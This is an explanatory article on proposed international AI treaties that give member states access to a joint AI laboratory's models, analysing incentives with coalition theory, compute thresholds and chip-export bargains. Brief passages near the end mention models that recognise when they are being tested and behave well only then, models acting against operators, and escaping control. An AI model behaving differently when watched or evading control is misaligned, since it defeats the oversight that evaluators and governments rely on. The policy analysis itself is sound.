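# Access to a joint AI laboratory's models and results as an incentive to join an AI treaty

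## Why a state would join, and what a joint lab could give it

Proponents of an international artificial intelligence (AI) treaty want states to agree to limit or forbid the development of the most capable AI systems until someone can show how to build them safely. Several proposals pair that limit with a joint laboratory, or joint lab, that member states would own and govern under the treaty. Only this lab could develop AI above the limit. No such treaty or lab exists. The proposed limit could be a compute threshold, which caps the number of arithmetic steps, called floating-point operations (FLOP), used to train a model. Member states would stop their own companies from crossing the threshold, and in return the lab would give them part of what it produces.

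*Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis, 2023) describes a joint lab whose members would order cloud-computing providers to block any training run above 10²⁴ FLOP, a limit chosen with the models of 2023 in mind. Members would also refuse to export AI chips to states that had not signed. The lab would begin with narrow scientific systems, and its first products would be discoveries like those from AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins. Sharing a discovery with one more state costs almost nothing, so every member could have it, and the paper gives this as a reason for states to join. A draft treaty from the same year goes further and offers members safe APIs, which would let them use the lab's models by sending requests to computers the lab controls.

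Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* lists a short-term monopoly among the aims of such a project, because a developer without rivals can slow down without being overtaken and can guard the model weights more easily. (The weights are the numbers learned in training, and anyone with a copy can run and alter the model without its developer.) *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) discusses a similar idea under the name "CERN for AI", after the European particle physics laboratory, and reports the argument that everyone should share in the benefits of AI because everyone bears some of the risk. Fairness may be a good reason for a lab to share what it produces, but it doesn't give a government a reason to restrain its own industry when other countries might restrain theirs instead.

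### Free riding on safety

Economists classify goods by whether one person's use leaves less for others and whether a supplier can exclude anyone. A barrel of oil is a private good because both are true of it. A stable climate is a public good because neither is. A club good can be used by many at once, but non-members can be excluded. In *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good*, Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues give satellite networks and academic journals as examples of club goods, and they class AI safety as a public good. If a treaty lowers the chance of a catastrophe that crosses borders, states that never signed also benefit, without having to restrain their AI companies.

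Climate economists have studied the same temptation since the early 1990s. In the standard model, which Carraro and Siniscalco (1997), in *International Environmental Agreements*, set out, countries play a game in two stages. Each first decides whether to sign. The signatories then choose their emissions together, as if they were one player, while every other country chooses alone. Write *P*(*S*) for what a country receives as a member of coalition *S*, and *Q*(*S*) for what it receives outside while *S* exists. The coalition is profitable if each member's *P*(*S*) is at least what that country would get with no agreement at all. Stability is a harder test, and it has two halves:

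- Internal stability: no member would do better by leaving. For each member, *P*(*S*) exceeds *Q*(*S* without that member).
- External stability: no outsider would do better by joining. For each outsider, *Q*(*S*) exceeds *P*(*S* with that outsider added).

An agreement can benefit every member and still fall apart, because each member compares staying with leaving while the others carry on. Grabisch, Parilina and colleagues (2026), in *Formation of international environmental agreements and payoff allocation*, review the literature and report that, in models without extra incentives, typically two or three countries sign. Under the common assumption of quadratic costs and benefits, at most four sign, however many countries there are. Hoel and de Zeeuw summarize the usual conclusion as being that stable coalitions are large when there is little to gain from cooperating, and otherwise typically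 very small.

### Tying safety to a club good

One remedy is to bundle the public good with a club good, meaning a benefit that only members receive. In *R&D Cooperation and the Stability of International Environmental Agreements* (1995), Carraro and Siniscalco linked an environmental agreement that was profitable but unstable to a joint research agreement that was both profitable and stable. A country that abandoned the emission cuts would also lose the shared technology, and in their model that loss was enough to keep the combined agreement stable. The joint lab does the same for AI, except that the treaty itself creates the club good.

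The result rests on assumptions, which Carraro and Siniscalco spell out in the 1997 paper:

- The research benefits stay largely among the signatories. If outsiders can copy the technology, the bundle loses its hold on them.
- All countries decide at the same time, and there is one agreement on offer. Those who decline cannot form a rival club.
- A country thinking of leaving expects the others to stay.
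- In the basic version, each country's payoff rises with the number of signatories, and the countries are alike.

Several of these assumptions look doubtful for AI. Countries differ enormously in what they can build, and a rival club is a real possibility. A small state can reasonably expect the others to stay if it leaves, because its departure would hardly be noticed. The United States or China has much less reason to expect this, since a treaty that one of them left might not survive. If we assume instead that any departure ends the agreement, a coalition is stable exactly when it is profitable, and large coalitions are far easier to sustain. A great power therefore has less room to free ride than the standard model suggests, though it may have other reasons to stay out.

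### What the lab could hand over

Whether the benefits stay among members depends on the kind of benefit. The table ranks five benefits a joint lab could supply by how much control over its models the lab would give up, starting with the least and ending with all of it.

| Item | What the member can do | What the lab keeps | Can non-members be shut out? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research findings | Read and apply them | The model, and the choice of what to release | Hardly, once a member publishes or passes them on |
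| Datasets | Analyse them, or train its own models on them | The model | Poorly; a copy is as good as the original |
| Results computed on request | Choose the question and receive the answer | Each run of the model, and the right to refuse | Yes, for every new request |
| API access | Put questions in volume and build services on the model | The weights, the records of use and the off switch | Yes, though users can resell or copy answers |
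| Model weights | Run, alter and copy the model | Nothing | Not after one copy escapes |

The lab's non-model outputs are findings, datasets, safety methods, evaluations and software tools. They are the easiest outputs to share but among the hardest to keep from outsiders, which weakens them as an incentive to join. A cure described in a journal, for example, is close to a public good, because a state can read the journal without signing the treaty. API access fits the theory of clubs better, because the lab can close an account at any time. The lab can also offer verified API access, which is restricted to users whose identity, organisation and purpose it has checked. However, a user who collects enough of a model's answers can train another model on them, a technique called distillation, and so reproduce part of the first model's ability.

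Research findings are at the top of the ranking, but findings about how to train AI are a serious exception. Unlike a finding about proteins, a finding about training can be worth more to a rival than months of API access. Hausenloy and colleagues expect their lab to look for ways to reach a given capability with smaller opaque models, for safety. Anyone who learned the method could apply it to the largest existing models and make them much stronger. Hausenloy and colleagues conclude that the lab should vet its research before sharing it, even with researchers from signatory countries.

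A broader classification comes from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research organisation. Dennis, Manning and colleagues (2025), in *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing*, define benefit sharing as efforts to support and speed up other countries' access to AI's economic or wider social benefits, and divide it into three kinds:

1. Resources for developing AI: computing power, skilled people, data, and information about training methods.
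2. Access to finished systems, through applications, APIs or openly released models.
3. Financial proceeds, such as part of a company's profits or of the tax revenue from AI.

Datasets and training methods are of the first kind, and API access and weights are of the second. A joint lab that earned revenue could also distribute it, but money is not in the table because paying it does not give up any control over a model.

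The GovAI paper also separates three motives for benefit sharing. The first is to raise growth and welfare in poorer countries. The second is technological self-determination, meaning a country's capacity to develop, adopt and regulate technology on its own terms. The third is geopolitical. Governments may share AI to win partners and markets, to make losing a race less frightening, or to draw other states into safety agreements by making access conditional on membership, much as nuclear suppliers offered civilian assistance to states that renounced the bomb. The joint-lab bargain falls under this third motive. It is in tension with self-determination, since a member accepts a ban on building the most advanced systems and then depends on somebody else's computers to use them. A government that highly values independence will see that dependence as a drawback.

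### When joining pays

A simple inequality, the participation condition, puts these considerations together. A state joins if

*d*(*m* − *o*) + *s* > *c*

where *m* is the value of members' access, *o* the outside option (what the state can obtain without joining), *d* the chance that the lab delivers access as promised, *s* the gain in the state's own safety from joining, and *c* the cost of its commitments. The first term comes from comparing two positions. Outside, the state has *o*. Inside, it has *m* with probability *d* and falls back on *o* otherwise, which on average is better than *o* by *d*(*m* − *o*).

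The term *s* covers only the extra safety that this state's own signature brings about. It is small for most countries, because they get the safety produced by everyone else's restraint whether they sign or not. If members' access is worth no more than the outside option, the first term vanishes and a state joins only if *s* exceeds *c*, which is the same calculation a free rider makes.

Some invented numbers show how the parts interact. Suppose *m* = 10, *o* = 4, *d* = 0.9, *s* = 0.5 and *c* = 5. The gain is 0.9 × 6 + 0.5 = 5.9, which is more than *c*, so the state joins. If a commercial developer releases a better product and *o* rises to 6, the gain drops to 0.9 × 4 + 0.5 = 4.1 and the state stays out. The state also stays out if *o* remains at 4 but confidence in delivery falls to *d* = 0.6, because the gain is then 0.6 × 6 + 0.5 = 4.1. With the other values unchanged, the state stays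 out once *o* reaches 5 or *d* falls to 0.75.

Both weaknesses have some basis in what is known about AI. On the outside option, Clare, Manning and Dennis warn in their summary of *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* that benefit sharing may be redundant if markets spread the technology anyway. They note that users in more than 150 countries have downloaded open models hundreds of millions of times, and that API prices for advanced models have been falling quickly. According to Dennis and colleagues, ChatGPT was unavailable in only seven UN member states and parts of Ukraine in January 2025. Most governments' outside option is therefore to buy the same commercial models as everyone else. A treaty could change this if the countries with leading developers signed first and enforced the compute threshold. Commercial models would then improve more slowly than the joint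 lab's, and *o* would shrink for late joiners, though not for the first signatories.

If anything, the inequality understates how likely delivery must be for a state to join, because it assumes that a member let down by the lab is no worse off than before. Dennis and colleagues point out that a country which had planned around promised benefits could be more vulnerable and more dependent after their withdrawal than if it had never had them. Suppose that a disappointed member in the example above is left with nothing instead of 4, perhaps because it has let its own industry or its commercial contracts lapse. The state would then join only if *d* were above 0.85, rather than 0.75.

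### When members want a newcomer

The states that already run the lab should offer access only if the newcomer's commitments are worth more to them than the added risk of misuse and leakage. For example, a user in the new member state could use the model for cyberattacks or weapons development, or someone could steal the weights, copy the lab's methods or distill the model.

Leaving aside findings about AI itself, this risk grows as one moves down the table from findings to weights, and very often the value to the recipient grows too. A bargain is possible only if some item or mix of items is valuable enough to satisfy the newcomer and harmless enough to satisfy the suppliers, and there may be no such item or mix. Blomquist and colleagues add that safety work and capability work are entangled, so even sharing safety methods can spread abilities the suppliers wanted to contain. Dennis and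 colleagues cite models of AI competition in which sharing technology narrows the gap between leader and laggard, which tempts the laggard into a race it would otherwise have avoided.

Hausenloy and colleagues would deal with the conflict by opening the moratorium to many states while limiting the most advanced research to a few people. They argue that states would still have strong incentives to join without access to the internal research, because of the economic benefits and the greater global safety. Global safety is a weak incentive, because states outside the treaty would get it too. Their case therefore depends on the economic benefits being large and confined to members.

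Commercial interest can also push suppliers toward a smaller club than safety requires. Carraro and Siniscalco consider an emissions agreement in which joint research gives members a competitive edge over outsiders. The edge shrinks as more countries share it, so each member's payoff first rises with the size of the coalition and then falls. The coalition that is best for its members may therefore be smaller than the one that would be stable, and some countries willing to cut emissions may be excluded. Such exclusion would be counterproductive for an AI treaty, since an unrestrained developer could work in any country left out.

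Members may not be willing to carry out the threat to exclude. *Back to Kyoto?* (Buchner, Carraro and colleagues, 2002) tested this in a simulation prompted by the US withdrawal from the Kyoto Protocol, the 1997 climate agreement. Europe, Japan and the former Soviet Union offered the United States a share in joint research only if it cut emissions. The parameter β measured how much extra knowledge went only to members of the research coalition. When β was 0.66 or higher, all four profited from the deal and none gained by leaving it. But the threat was mostly not credible. Over the period to 2050, at every value of β tested, at least one of the three partners did not prefer excluding the United States to sharing research with it even if it refused to cut emissions. The partners had more to gain from joint research than the United States did, and in the model those gains outweighed the environmental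 ones. The simulation also favoured the deal by leaving out international emissions trading, which would have reduced the need for new technology.

The logic of a simulation of six world regions applies to an AI treaty too, although one simulation cannot settle how such a treaty would work. A threat to exclude a state from the lab is believable when that state would contribute little, and much less believable when the lab needs its chips, researchers and companies.

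### Three kinds of state

States with frontier developers, the companies at the leading edge of general-purpose AI, would enter the bargain mainly as suppliers. Dennis and colleagues counted chiefly the United States and China in this group as of January 2025. Such a state already has its own models, so *o* is close to *m* and may exceed it, while *c* is enormous because the treaty stops its most valuable companies from advancing. Access to a joint lab will not make up the difference, but *s* might, since the state's own developers are a large part of the danger. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) models the choice as a game in which each side weighs the prize for winning a race against the probability that the race ends in catastrophe. For plausible values of both, even a leader with an 80 per cent chance of winning could rationally sign,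 and a laggard could make signing more likely by offering concessions. Those concessions would go from the weaker state to the stronger, the reverse of what joint-lab proposals usually emphasise.

The offer seems best suited to middle powers. The term has no settled definition; *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) applies it to advanced economies outside the United States and China. These countries have the industry and skills to use a strong model, but most lack the computing power to train one. The Paris Peace Forum's *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (2025) estimates that the United States controls about 75 per cent of the world's AI computing capacity, China 15 per cent and the European Union 5 per cent. Middle powers must therefore choose between relying on foreign systems, which risks coercion, and falling behind.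 A joint lab in which they held a vote could offer them something better. But the *Blueprint* also argues that they could pool their computing power, talent and data to build competitive frontier models themselves. If they believe that, their alternative to joining is considerably better than a commercial subscription, and the joint lab has to offer more than that alternative.

The commitments would demand little of low-income states, because few have any company near a plausible threshold. The problem is *m*, since an API is worth little to a clinic without an internet connection. Dennis and colleagues report that about a third of the world's population lacks reliable internet access, and in Sub-Saharan Africa only 37 per cent of people were online in 2023. A new vaccine, a crop dataset or a cash transfer might be worth a lot to these states. Suppliers may see little value in a country's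 promise not to build what it could not build anyway. But Hausenloy and colleagues expect chips to become cheaper and more widely available, which would make every territory a possible site for a forbidden training run.

The benefits to such states would also depend on the lab's research. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* contrasts a lab that trains frontier models with one devoted to public goods such as clean energy and medical research. The second kind would presumably suit poorer members better, but they may have little influence over the choice. *The Global Majority in International AI Governance* (2026) finds a "glaring absence" of leadership from Global Majority countries (those in Africa, Asia, Latin America and other regions where most people live) in the summits and agreements that have shaped AI governance so far.

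## The 2023 treaty draft with a joint laboratory and safe APIs

Tolga Bilge, a British forecaster who was then a master's student in mathematics, led one of the first attempts to draft this bargain as a treaty. His 2023 draft, the Treaty on Artificial Intelligence Safety and Cooperation (TAISC), would create an international commission and a Joint AI Safety Laboratory. According to *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025), which reviews the draft alongside other proposals, only the joint lab would be allowed to develop models above 10²³ FLOP, and nobody, including the lab, could develop models above 2.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

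Bilge also led an open letter calling for an AI treaty, published just before the first global AI safety summit in Britain in November 2023. Its signatories include the Turing Award winner Yoshua Bengio and Yi Zeng, a Chinese expert on AI governance who had recently briefed the UN Security Council. The letter suggests four components for a treaty: compute thresholds that fall as algorithms improve, a "CERN for AI safety", a commission to monitor compliance, and "safe APIs". The press release, *Top AI and Policy Experts Call for an International AI Safety Treaty* (2023), lists the first three but omits the safe APIs, so the promoters evidently did not think access to models was their main selling point.

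### Where the thresholds fall today

Comparing the thresholds with well-known models makes them easier to judge. A standard approximation of training compute multiplies six operations by the number of parameters in use and the number of tokens (roughly, word fragments) in the training text. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model with openly available weights, uses 37 billion parameters at a time and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, which gives 6 × (37 × 10⁹) × (14.8 × 10¹²), or about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

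| Model | Year | Training compute (FLOP) | Who could have trained it under TAISC? |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 2020 | about 3 × 10²³ | Joint lab only |
| GPT-4 | 2023 | about 2 × 10²⁵ (outside estimate) | Joint lab only |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 2024 | about 3 × 10²⁴ | Joint lab only |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 2024 | about 4 × 10²⁵ | Nobody |
| Largest runs of 2025 | 2025 | several times 10²⁶ (outside estimates) | Nobody |

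The lower threshold would have stopped a private company from training GPT-3, which came out three years before the draft. The upper one is slightly above the usual estimate of the compute used to train GPT-4, the strongest public model when Bilge was writing. Meta passed it in July 2024 with Llama 3.1 405B, whose weights anyone can download, so under the original numbers the joint lab could never use as much compute on a model as Meta already has.

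Governments have set higher thresholds than TAISC's, with much milder consequences. The EU's AI Act puts extra duties on developers of models trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP, and a 2023 US executive order, since revoked, required developers to report on models trained with more than 10²⁶. TAISC would end private development at 10²³ FLOP, a hundredth of the EU threshold.

Compute is only a proxy for capability, and a lab using today's methods could train a far more capable model with 2.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP than OpenAI could in 2023. DeepSeek-V3 beats the original GPT-4 on most tests with about a sixth of its estimated compute. The letter calls for lowering thresholds to offset such improvements. If better methods halve the compute needed for a given capability each year, a ceiling meant to hold capability constant must fall from 2.5 × 10²⁵ to about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP in three years. The lab's best permitted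 model would then stay at roughly the 2023 level until somebody raised the ceiling.

Scholefield and colleagues also mention a dispute over which computing should count toward the limits. Some researchers would count only the main training run, while others would also count later refinement of the model and the computing it does when answering. The choice matters more than it did in 2023, because many models now give better answers when they compute for longer. A ceiling that left out this computing would let the lab offer something stronger than the table suggests. It would also let companies below the lower threshold improve their models without breaking the rule.

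### What a member would get

The letter describes safe APIs in one sentence. They are meant to reduce the incentive to race by giving access to AI models whose capabilities stay "within estimated safe limits".

The sentence doesn't specify whether these models would come from the joint lab or from companies, and it doesn't restrict access to signatories. The second omission matters for the bargain because slowing a race and rewarding membership, though both sensible aims, require different access rules. Opening the API to everyone might well slow a race, since a state that can use a strong model has less need to build one, but it would give no government a reason to sign. Reserving the API for members would give governments that reason, but those outside the treaty would still have the same motive to build their own models.

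TAISC's lab would also research AI safety and the alignment problem, which is how to get an AI system to pursue the goals its designers intend. The lab could give members its evaluations and safety methods, but these would make a poor reward. They are easy to copy, and members are safer if outsiders use good safety methods too. The lab would therefore be foolish to withhold them from a country as a penalty for not joining, except for methods that also make models more capable.

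### Related designs

The MAGIC consortium's monopoly would start at a threshold ten times higher than TAISC's. The consortium would first share scientific discoveries with members, once the lab had checked that they posed no safety risk, and later general-purpose systems, if the lab judged them safe enough. Hausenloy and colleagues expect these systems to automate a large fraction of economic work, and they want members to share the resulting profits fairly. They say member states would deploy the systems, but not whether each member would hold a copy or send requests to the lab. This is a serious gap because the plan relies on keeping advanced AI in one place.

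In the *Framework Convention on Global AI Challenges* (2024), Duncan Cass-Beggs and colleagues at the Centre for International Governance Innovation (CIGI), a Canadian think tank, use risk instead of FLOP to determine which systems an international joint lab would develop. The lab would develop systems whose risk exceeds a "tolerable" level, but nobody could develop those with "unacceptable" risk until adequate controls existed. The lab would also run the high-risk systems itself, so other countries would get the results but not the systems. Distributing AI's benefits globally is one of the convention's main objectives, but it leaves the specifics to later protocols, as it does for limits on risk, so a state that signed would mostly be agreeing to negotiate. CIGI has continued this work with *A Joint International AI Lab* (Cass-Beggs, da Mota and Reddy, 2025), which considers the lab's design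 separately from the convention.

The first phase of *A Narrow Path* (2024), which Bilge wrote with Andrea Miotti and two others, is a 20-year moratorium on the most powerful models, with national licensing for large ones and a ban on AI systems that improve other AI systems. A joint research project called GUARD starts in the next phase. Governments would therefore have to accept the restrictions before they could benefit from a joint lab, and a government that doubted the later phase would happen would have little reason to accept the first. It would be easier to persuade governments to join if members had exclusive use of the best safety-tested models from the beginning.

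Another treaty text, *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023), drew directly on TAISC. It would prohibit developing, possessing or using systems above 10²⁴ FLOP. An international agency would study very powerful systems and could lift the moratorium once it had compelling evidence that it could build them safely. Parties would also work to distribute the benefits of safe AI "globally". One commenter on *International treaty for global compute caps*, an online post about this treaty, suspected that the benefits clause might deter some countries. That seems plausible, because the leading countries would be paying for something that non-signatories also received.

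The ban on use could strengthen the case for a joint lab, because members would lose access to existing commercial and open models and have fewer alternatives to the lab's own. But governments would have to confiscate tools that their citizens and companies already use. Anyone with a private copy of DeepSeek-V3 would be in breach. A ban limited to new training runs is much easier to enforce, but the lab would have to compete with every model already in circulation.

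An AI treaty doesn't have to give its parties access to models. Under *Article XIII* of another draft, from If Anyone Builds It, parties get access to models they did not train only if the owner grants it.

### A ceiling that is both safe and attractive

The central difficulty with every version of the offer is that the shared model must be capable enough to attract states but still safe to share. A state that cares mainly about capability will find the offer attractive only if the lab's model is more capable than the best one it can get elsewhere. Once the best model available elsewhere reaches the highest level of capability that is safe to share, the lab can no longer safely offer such a state anything better.

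This creates a timing problem. Early on, the lab could offer a model that is both safe and better than the alternatives, but governments have seen little harm and may not want a treaty. Scholefield and colleagues think the public and policymakers may respond only to evidence of concrete harm. By the time that evidence exists, companies may already be selling models above *L*. A lab that kept to its ceiling would then be offering governments weaker models than they could buy.

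Hausenloy and colleagues largely concede that safe models will be weaker. They call the performance a developer gives up by choosing a safer design the "safety tax". They mention several possible designs, including systems that imitate human reasoning step by step, but acknowledge that none could compete with today's opaque models if those received more compute. They also cite the Montreal Protocol, which phased out the chemicals damaging the ozone layer. Industry could switch to safer substitutes for those chemicals. A capped model would be a comparable substitute only if it did most of what users wanted from an uncapped one, and the safety tax is a reason to doubt that it would.

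Members could widen the gap between *E* and *L* by holding *E* down, which would mean stopping their own companies and withholding chips from outsiders, although old open-weight models would remain available. They could also raise *L* by providing access through an API. A lab that checks users and refuses dangerous requests can safely offer a stronger model this way than it could release as weights, although how much stronger depends on how well the controls work.

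Building specialised systems may be more promising. A narrow system can be far ahead of any other in one science and still be useless for planning a cyberattack or evading its operators. MAGIC's first stage relies on this. Narrow systems are not necessarily safe, since a powerful model of biology could help someone design a pathogen, but the lab would have fewer dangers to look for.

### What different states would gain

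The United States and China could easily build anything that TAISC would allow the lab to build. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Blueprint for multinational AI development* (2025) puts AI computing power in October 2025 at the equivalent of 1,079,000 H100s (a widely used Nvidia chip) for the United States, 231,000 for China and 79,000 for the other G7 countries together. If each chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations per second, about 40 per cent of its rated maximum, a training run of 2.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP would take the American chips about 16 hours, the Chinese chips about three days and the remaining G7 chips about nine days. No country could in practice gather all its chips for a single run, but a small fraction of the American or Chinese total would be enough.

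API access to a capped model would therefore be worth almost nothing to either great power. Each could gain assurance that the other had stopped, and a place inside the lab from which to see what the other's researchers knew. Both would also benefit from new medicines or materials that the lab discovered. But the assurance would come from verifying the limits, which a treaty could do without a lab. China has another reason to cooperate while it depends on imported chips, because exclusion would harm it. That reason will weaken as its own chip industry improves.

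Goldstein and Salib (2025) argue in *The Case for a Joint U.S.-China AI Lab* that the two countries should jointly back the best AI lab in the world. This would be a much better offer to a great power than a capped API. However, a lab can't be the world's best while staying below a cap that Meta exceeded in 2024, unless companies withdraw the stronger models they already sell. To attract great powers by being the best, a lab would need a far higher cap than TAISC's and a correspondingly better argument that its models were safe.

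The nine-day figure suggests that middle powers could realistically pool their resources instead of joining, since together they could probably build a model near the lab's ceiling. A middle power acting alone is in a weaker position and might find the offer worthwhile. MAGIC's ban on chip exports would also give all of them a reason to join, but they would then be joining more to avoid losing chips than to gain access to an API.

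The ceiling matters least to low-income states. A model of GPT-4's standard can translate, tutor and summarise documents well enough to be useful. These countries can already download open models that are at least as good, but running a large one requires expensive hardware. A free or subsidised API would save them that expense. Whether the lab pays for the service may matter more to them than how advanced its model is.

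### Why testing cannot certify the ceiling

So far *L* has been treated as known, but the safe limits in the letter are "estimated", and the estimates are poor. The UK's AI Security Institute wrote in 2024 that evaluations, which test what a model can do and how it behaves, could not certify that a system was safe. Scholefield and colleagues explain some of the reasons. Small changes in the wording of a question can considerably alter a model's score, and testers can't anticipate every way a model might cause harm or every ability that would make the harm possible.

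This was still the situation in October 2026. By then it was also well known that some models can recognise when they are being tested, so their good behaviour in a test is weaker evidence of how they will behave in use.

Luca Righetti, whose argument Scholefield and colleagues summarise, points out that a model that fails a test of a dangerous ability is probably safe in that respect, but one that passes may or may not be dangerous. For example, a model that answers biology questions correctly may still be unable to help a novice make a weapon. Righetti therefore recommends harder tests with less ambiguous results, such as a randomised trial of whether non-experts can do dangerous work with a model's help.

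The same asymmetry affects safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system's risks are acceptably low. Marie Buhl and colleagues expect that in the short term these will often rely on evaluations showing that a model lacks some dangerous ability. This works for a model too weak to do harm, but a model strong enough to attract members will often have that ability, so the lab would have to show instead that its safeguards prevent misuse and that the model won't act against its operators. Buhl and colleagues hope that mathematical models and formal proofs will eventually support safety cases, but such proofs don't exist yet, so a lab can't use them to set its ceiling today.

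Scholefield and colleagues report the concern that companies have a conflict of interest when they evaluate their own products. A joint lab would have a similar conflict, since the governments voting on whether a model was safe would also be waiting to use it. They would feel the most pressure to approve a stronger model when commercial alternatives were improving and members were thinking of leaving. Outside evaluators with access to the model's weights would help, as long as the members couldn't overrule them.

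### Should the joint lab be exempt?

Some critics think the lab should not be allowed to exceed the compute cap at all. The reader who questioned Miotti's benefits clause called an exemption for MAGIC a very bad idea. The case for a cap is that nobody, including an international organisation, knows how to build highly advanced AI safely. If the cap is so low that exceeding it is clearly safe, governments will want to exceed it for their own important projects. Exceeding a cap high enough to mark real danger would be dangerous even if only the lab did it.

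TAISC's upper limit partly answers this objection, because it also applies to the lab. The lab's exemption covers a range of compute in which the largest run uses 250 times as much as the smallest. One could reasonably believe that models in this range are too risky for dozens of competing companies but acceptable for one careful lab. The objection applies more strongly to MAGIC, which sets no fixed upper limit for its own research.

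The lab that Hausenloy and colleagues propose would start with models at about the level of GPT-4 and try to make equally capable versions that were provably safe. It would move on to stronger models only after that succeeded, and slowly, and it would stop if it could not prove safety. The facility would have no internet connection, and researchers would pass strict background checks and work in separate compartments. These measures would do a lot to prevent theft but less to prevent a model from escaping control, which is the critic's main worry. Nobody yet has a method for proving that a general-purpose model of this kind is safe.

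A better defence compares the lab with what would happen without it. Forethought tentatively favours an international project over regulated private companies, partly because a monopoly would allow more time for safety work. It also lists concentration of power and less innovation as drawbacks, and has doubts about bureaucracy and poor decisions. The argument is good if the realistic alternative is a race between companies. It is much weaker if governments can enforce a complete halt, because the lab then creates a danger that would otherwise be absent. A treaty strong enough to give one lab a worldwide monopoly might well be strong enough to enforce the halt.

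Scholefield and colleagues reject the exemption and propose a conditional treaty. Any developer could work above the threshold if it convinced public AI safety institutes that its model posed no unacceptable risk. Otherwise, governments would pause the work. An international lab would follow the same rules as a company. The proposal meets the critic's demand for equal treatment, but it depends heavily on the evaluations whose limits Scholefield and colleagues describe.

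Equal treatment would also make the lab a weaker incentive to join the treaty. If companies can develop models as strong as the lab's, states can buy access from them without joining. The monopoly that critics consider dangerous makes the lab's API scarce enough to give states a reason to sign. Scholefield and colleagues do not need that scarcity, because their treaty doesn't rely on a joint lab to attract members. Of the incentives they consider, they find benefit sharing and trade more promising than joint research and development.

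## Proposals that pay members in chips and market access

Several proposals would reward treaty members without a joint laboratory. States that accept common safety rules could keep buying AI chips, or keep selling their goods to other members, while states that refuse would be cut off. In the participation condition, *d*(*m* − *o*) + *s* > *c*, a joint lab raises *m*, the value of members' access. Cutting off outsiders instead lowers *o*, the outside option, so joining can become worthwhile even if it brings a state nothing new.

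### Chips in return for safety rules

Cullen O'Keefe's *Chips for Peace* (2024) takes its name from Atoms for Peace, President Eisenhower's 1953 initiative on civilian nuclear technology. The United States and its democratic allies would form the core of the scheme, and most other states could join if they accepted three commitments:

1. Safety regulation. Members would hold every frontier system developed or deployed on their territory to common standards, aimed only at catastrophic risks. They would monitor the largest computing providers to find developers who ignored the standards.
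2. Benefit sharing. The states that gain most from AI would pay for programmes that spread the gains, especially to members in the Global South.
3. Non-proliferation. Members would prevent non-members from building or acquiring high-risk systems, chiefly through export controls on chips and cloud computing.

Recipient states could choose among subsidised access to frontier models, help adapting them to local needs, computing capacity reserved for running them, support for domestic skills and infrastructure, and cash. The package could therefore include API access, but it would come from existing developers rather than a joint lab.

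States with frontier developers would pay for these benefits, regulate their own companies, restrict chip sales to outsiders and accept reviews by inspectors and other members. This is much less than TAISC or MAGIC would require of them. Their companies could train models of any size, provided the models met the standards, and a model without dangerous abilities would fall outside the scheme. The cost *c* is therefore lower. O'Keefe expects the scheme to work best while private companies do most of the development, because governments may be less willing to restrain their own projects.

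The scheme's power comes from the chip supply chain. O'Keefe estimates that the United States and its democratic allies contribute more than 90 per cent of the chain's value. In 2024 the Taiwanese company TSMC made about 90 per cent of advanced AI chips, and only ASML, a Dutch company, could make the lithography machines needed to produce them. A member that broke the rules would risk expulsion and losing access to frontier hardware and software.

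*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) describes the chip bargain in more detail. An international agency would set safety standards and monitor whether states complied. Parties to a separate Secure Chips Agreement would refuse to export large quantities of the most advanced chips to any state that the agency had not found compliant. A state that later met the standards could start buying again. Belfield estimates that the restricted chips make up less than 1 per cent of high-end chips.

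Belfield gives two reasons to think the refusal would be effective. Many steps in chip production depend on one to three companies, whereas each item controlled by the Nuclear Suppliers Group, a club of nuclear exporters, has 6 to 59 manufacturers. Chips also go out of date within years or even months, so a state cannot stay competitive by hoarding them.

### Supervised chips under a halt

Staff at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American research organisation, want a much stricter agreement. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, argue that nobody knows how to build superintelligence (AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks) without risking human extinction. They want states to prevent anyone from building it, potentially for decades. Their draft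 sets three limits:

- Nobody could train a new model with more than 10²⁴ FLOP.
- Nobody could spend more than 10²³ FLOP on further training of a model that existed before the agreement.
- Training runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP would need written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site, and could use only methods on an approved list.

The agreement's highest limit is the same as MAGIC's and less than a third of the compute used to train DeepSeek-V3. Unlike MAGIC, the agreement has no exemption for a joint lab, but its technical body could make exceptions for uses such as medical technology and self-driving vehicles.

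The United States and China would be the only initial members of the governing council. They would have to agree on every new policy, and either could veto the technical body's decisions. Scher and colleagues justify this by the two countries' lead in AI and their influence over other governments, which they think would bring nearly all other states into the treaty. Those states would accept inspections but have no vote unless the two founders admitted them to the council.

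Within 120 days, members would have to move any cluster more powerful than 16 H100s into facilities open to inspectors. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. Scher and colleagues calculate that such a cluster would need about a week for a training run of 10²² FLOP, so a secret run of 10²⁴ FLOP would take about two years.

Members could use the supervised chips to run existing models and build specialised ones. Non-members could own neither these chips nor the factories that make them. Scher and colleagues suggest that security and access to AI infrastructure could encourage states to join, with economic sanctions if those were not enough. But most governments would only be allowed to keep doing, under inspection, what they already do without it. The United States and China would gain something more valuable, the assurance that the other had stopped. The bargain therefore depends on *s*,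 and Scher and colleagues acknowledge that in mid-2025 neither government was worried enough to agree to a halt.

They reject an early joint lab because they think an international body would not know how to align a very advanced system any better than a company would. Their plan includes a globally monitored development project only as one possible condition for lifting the restrictions.

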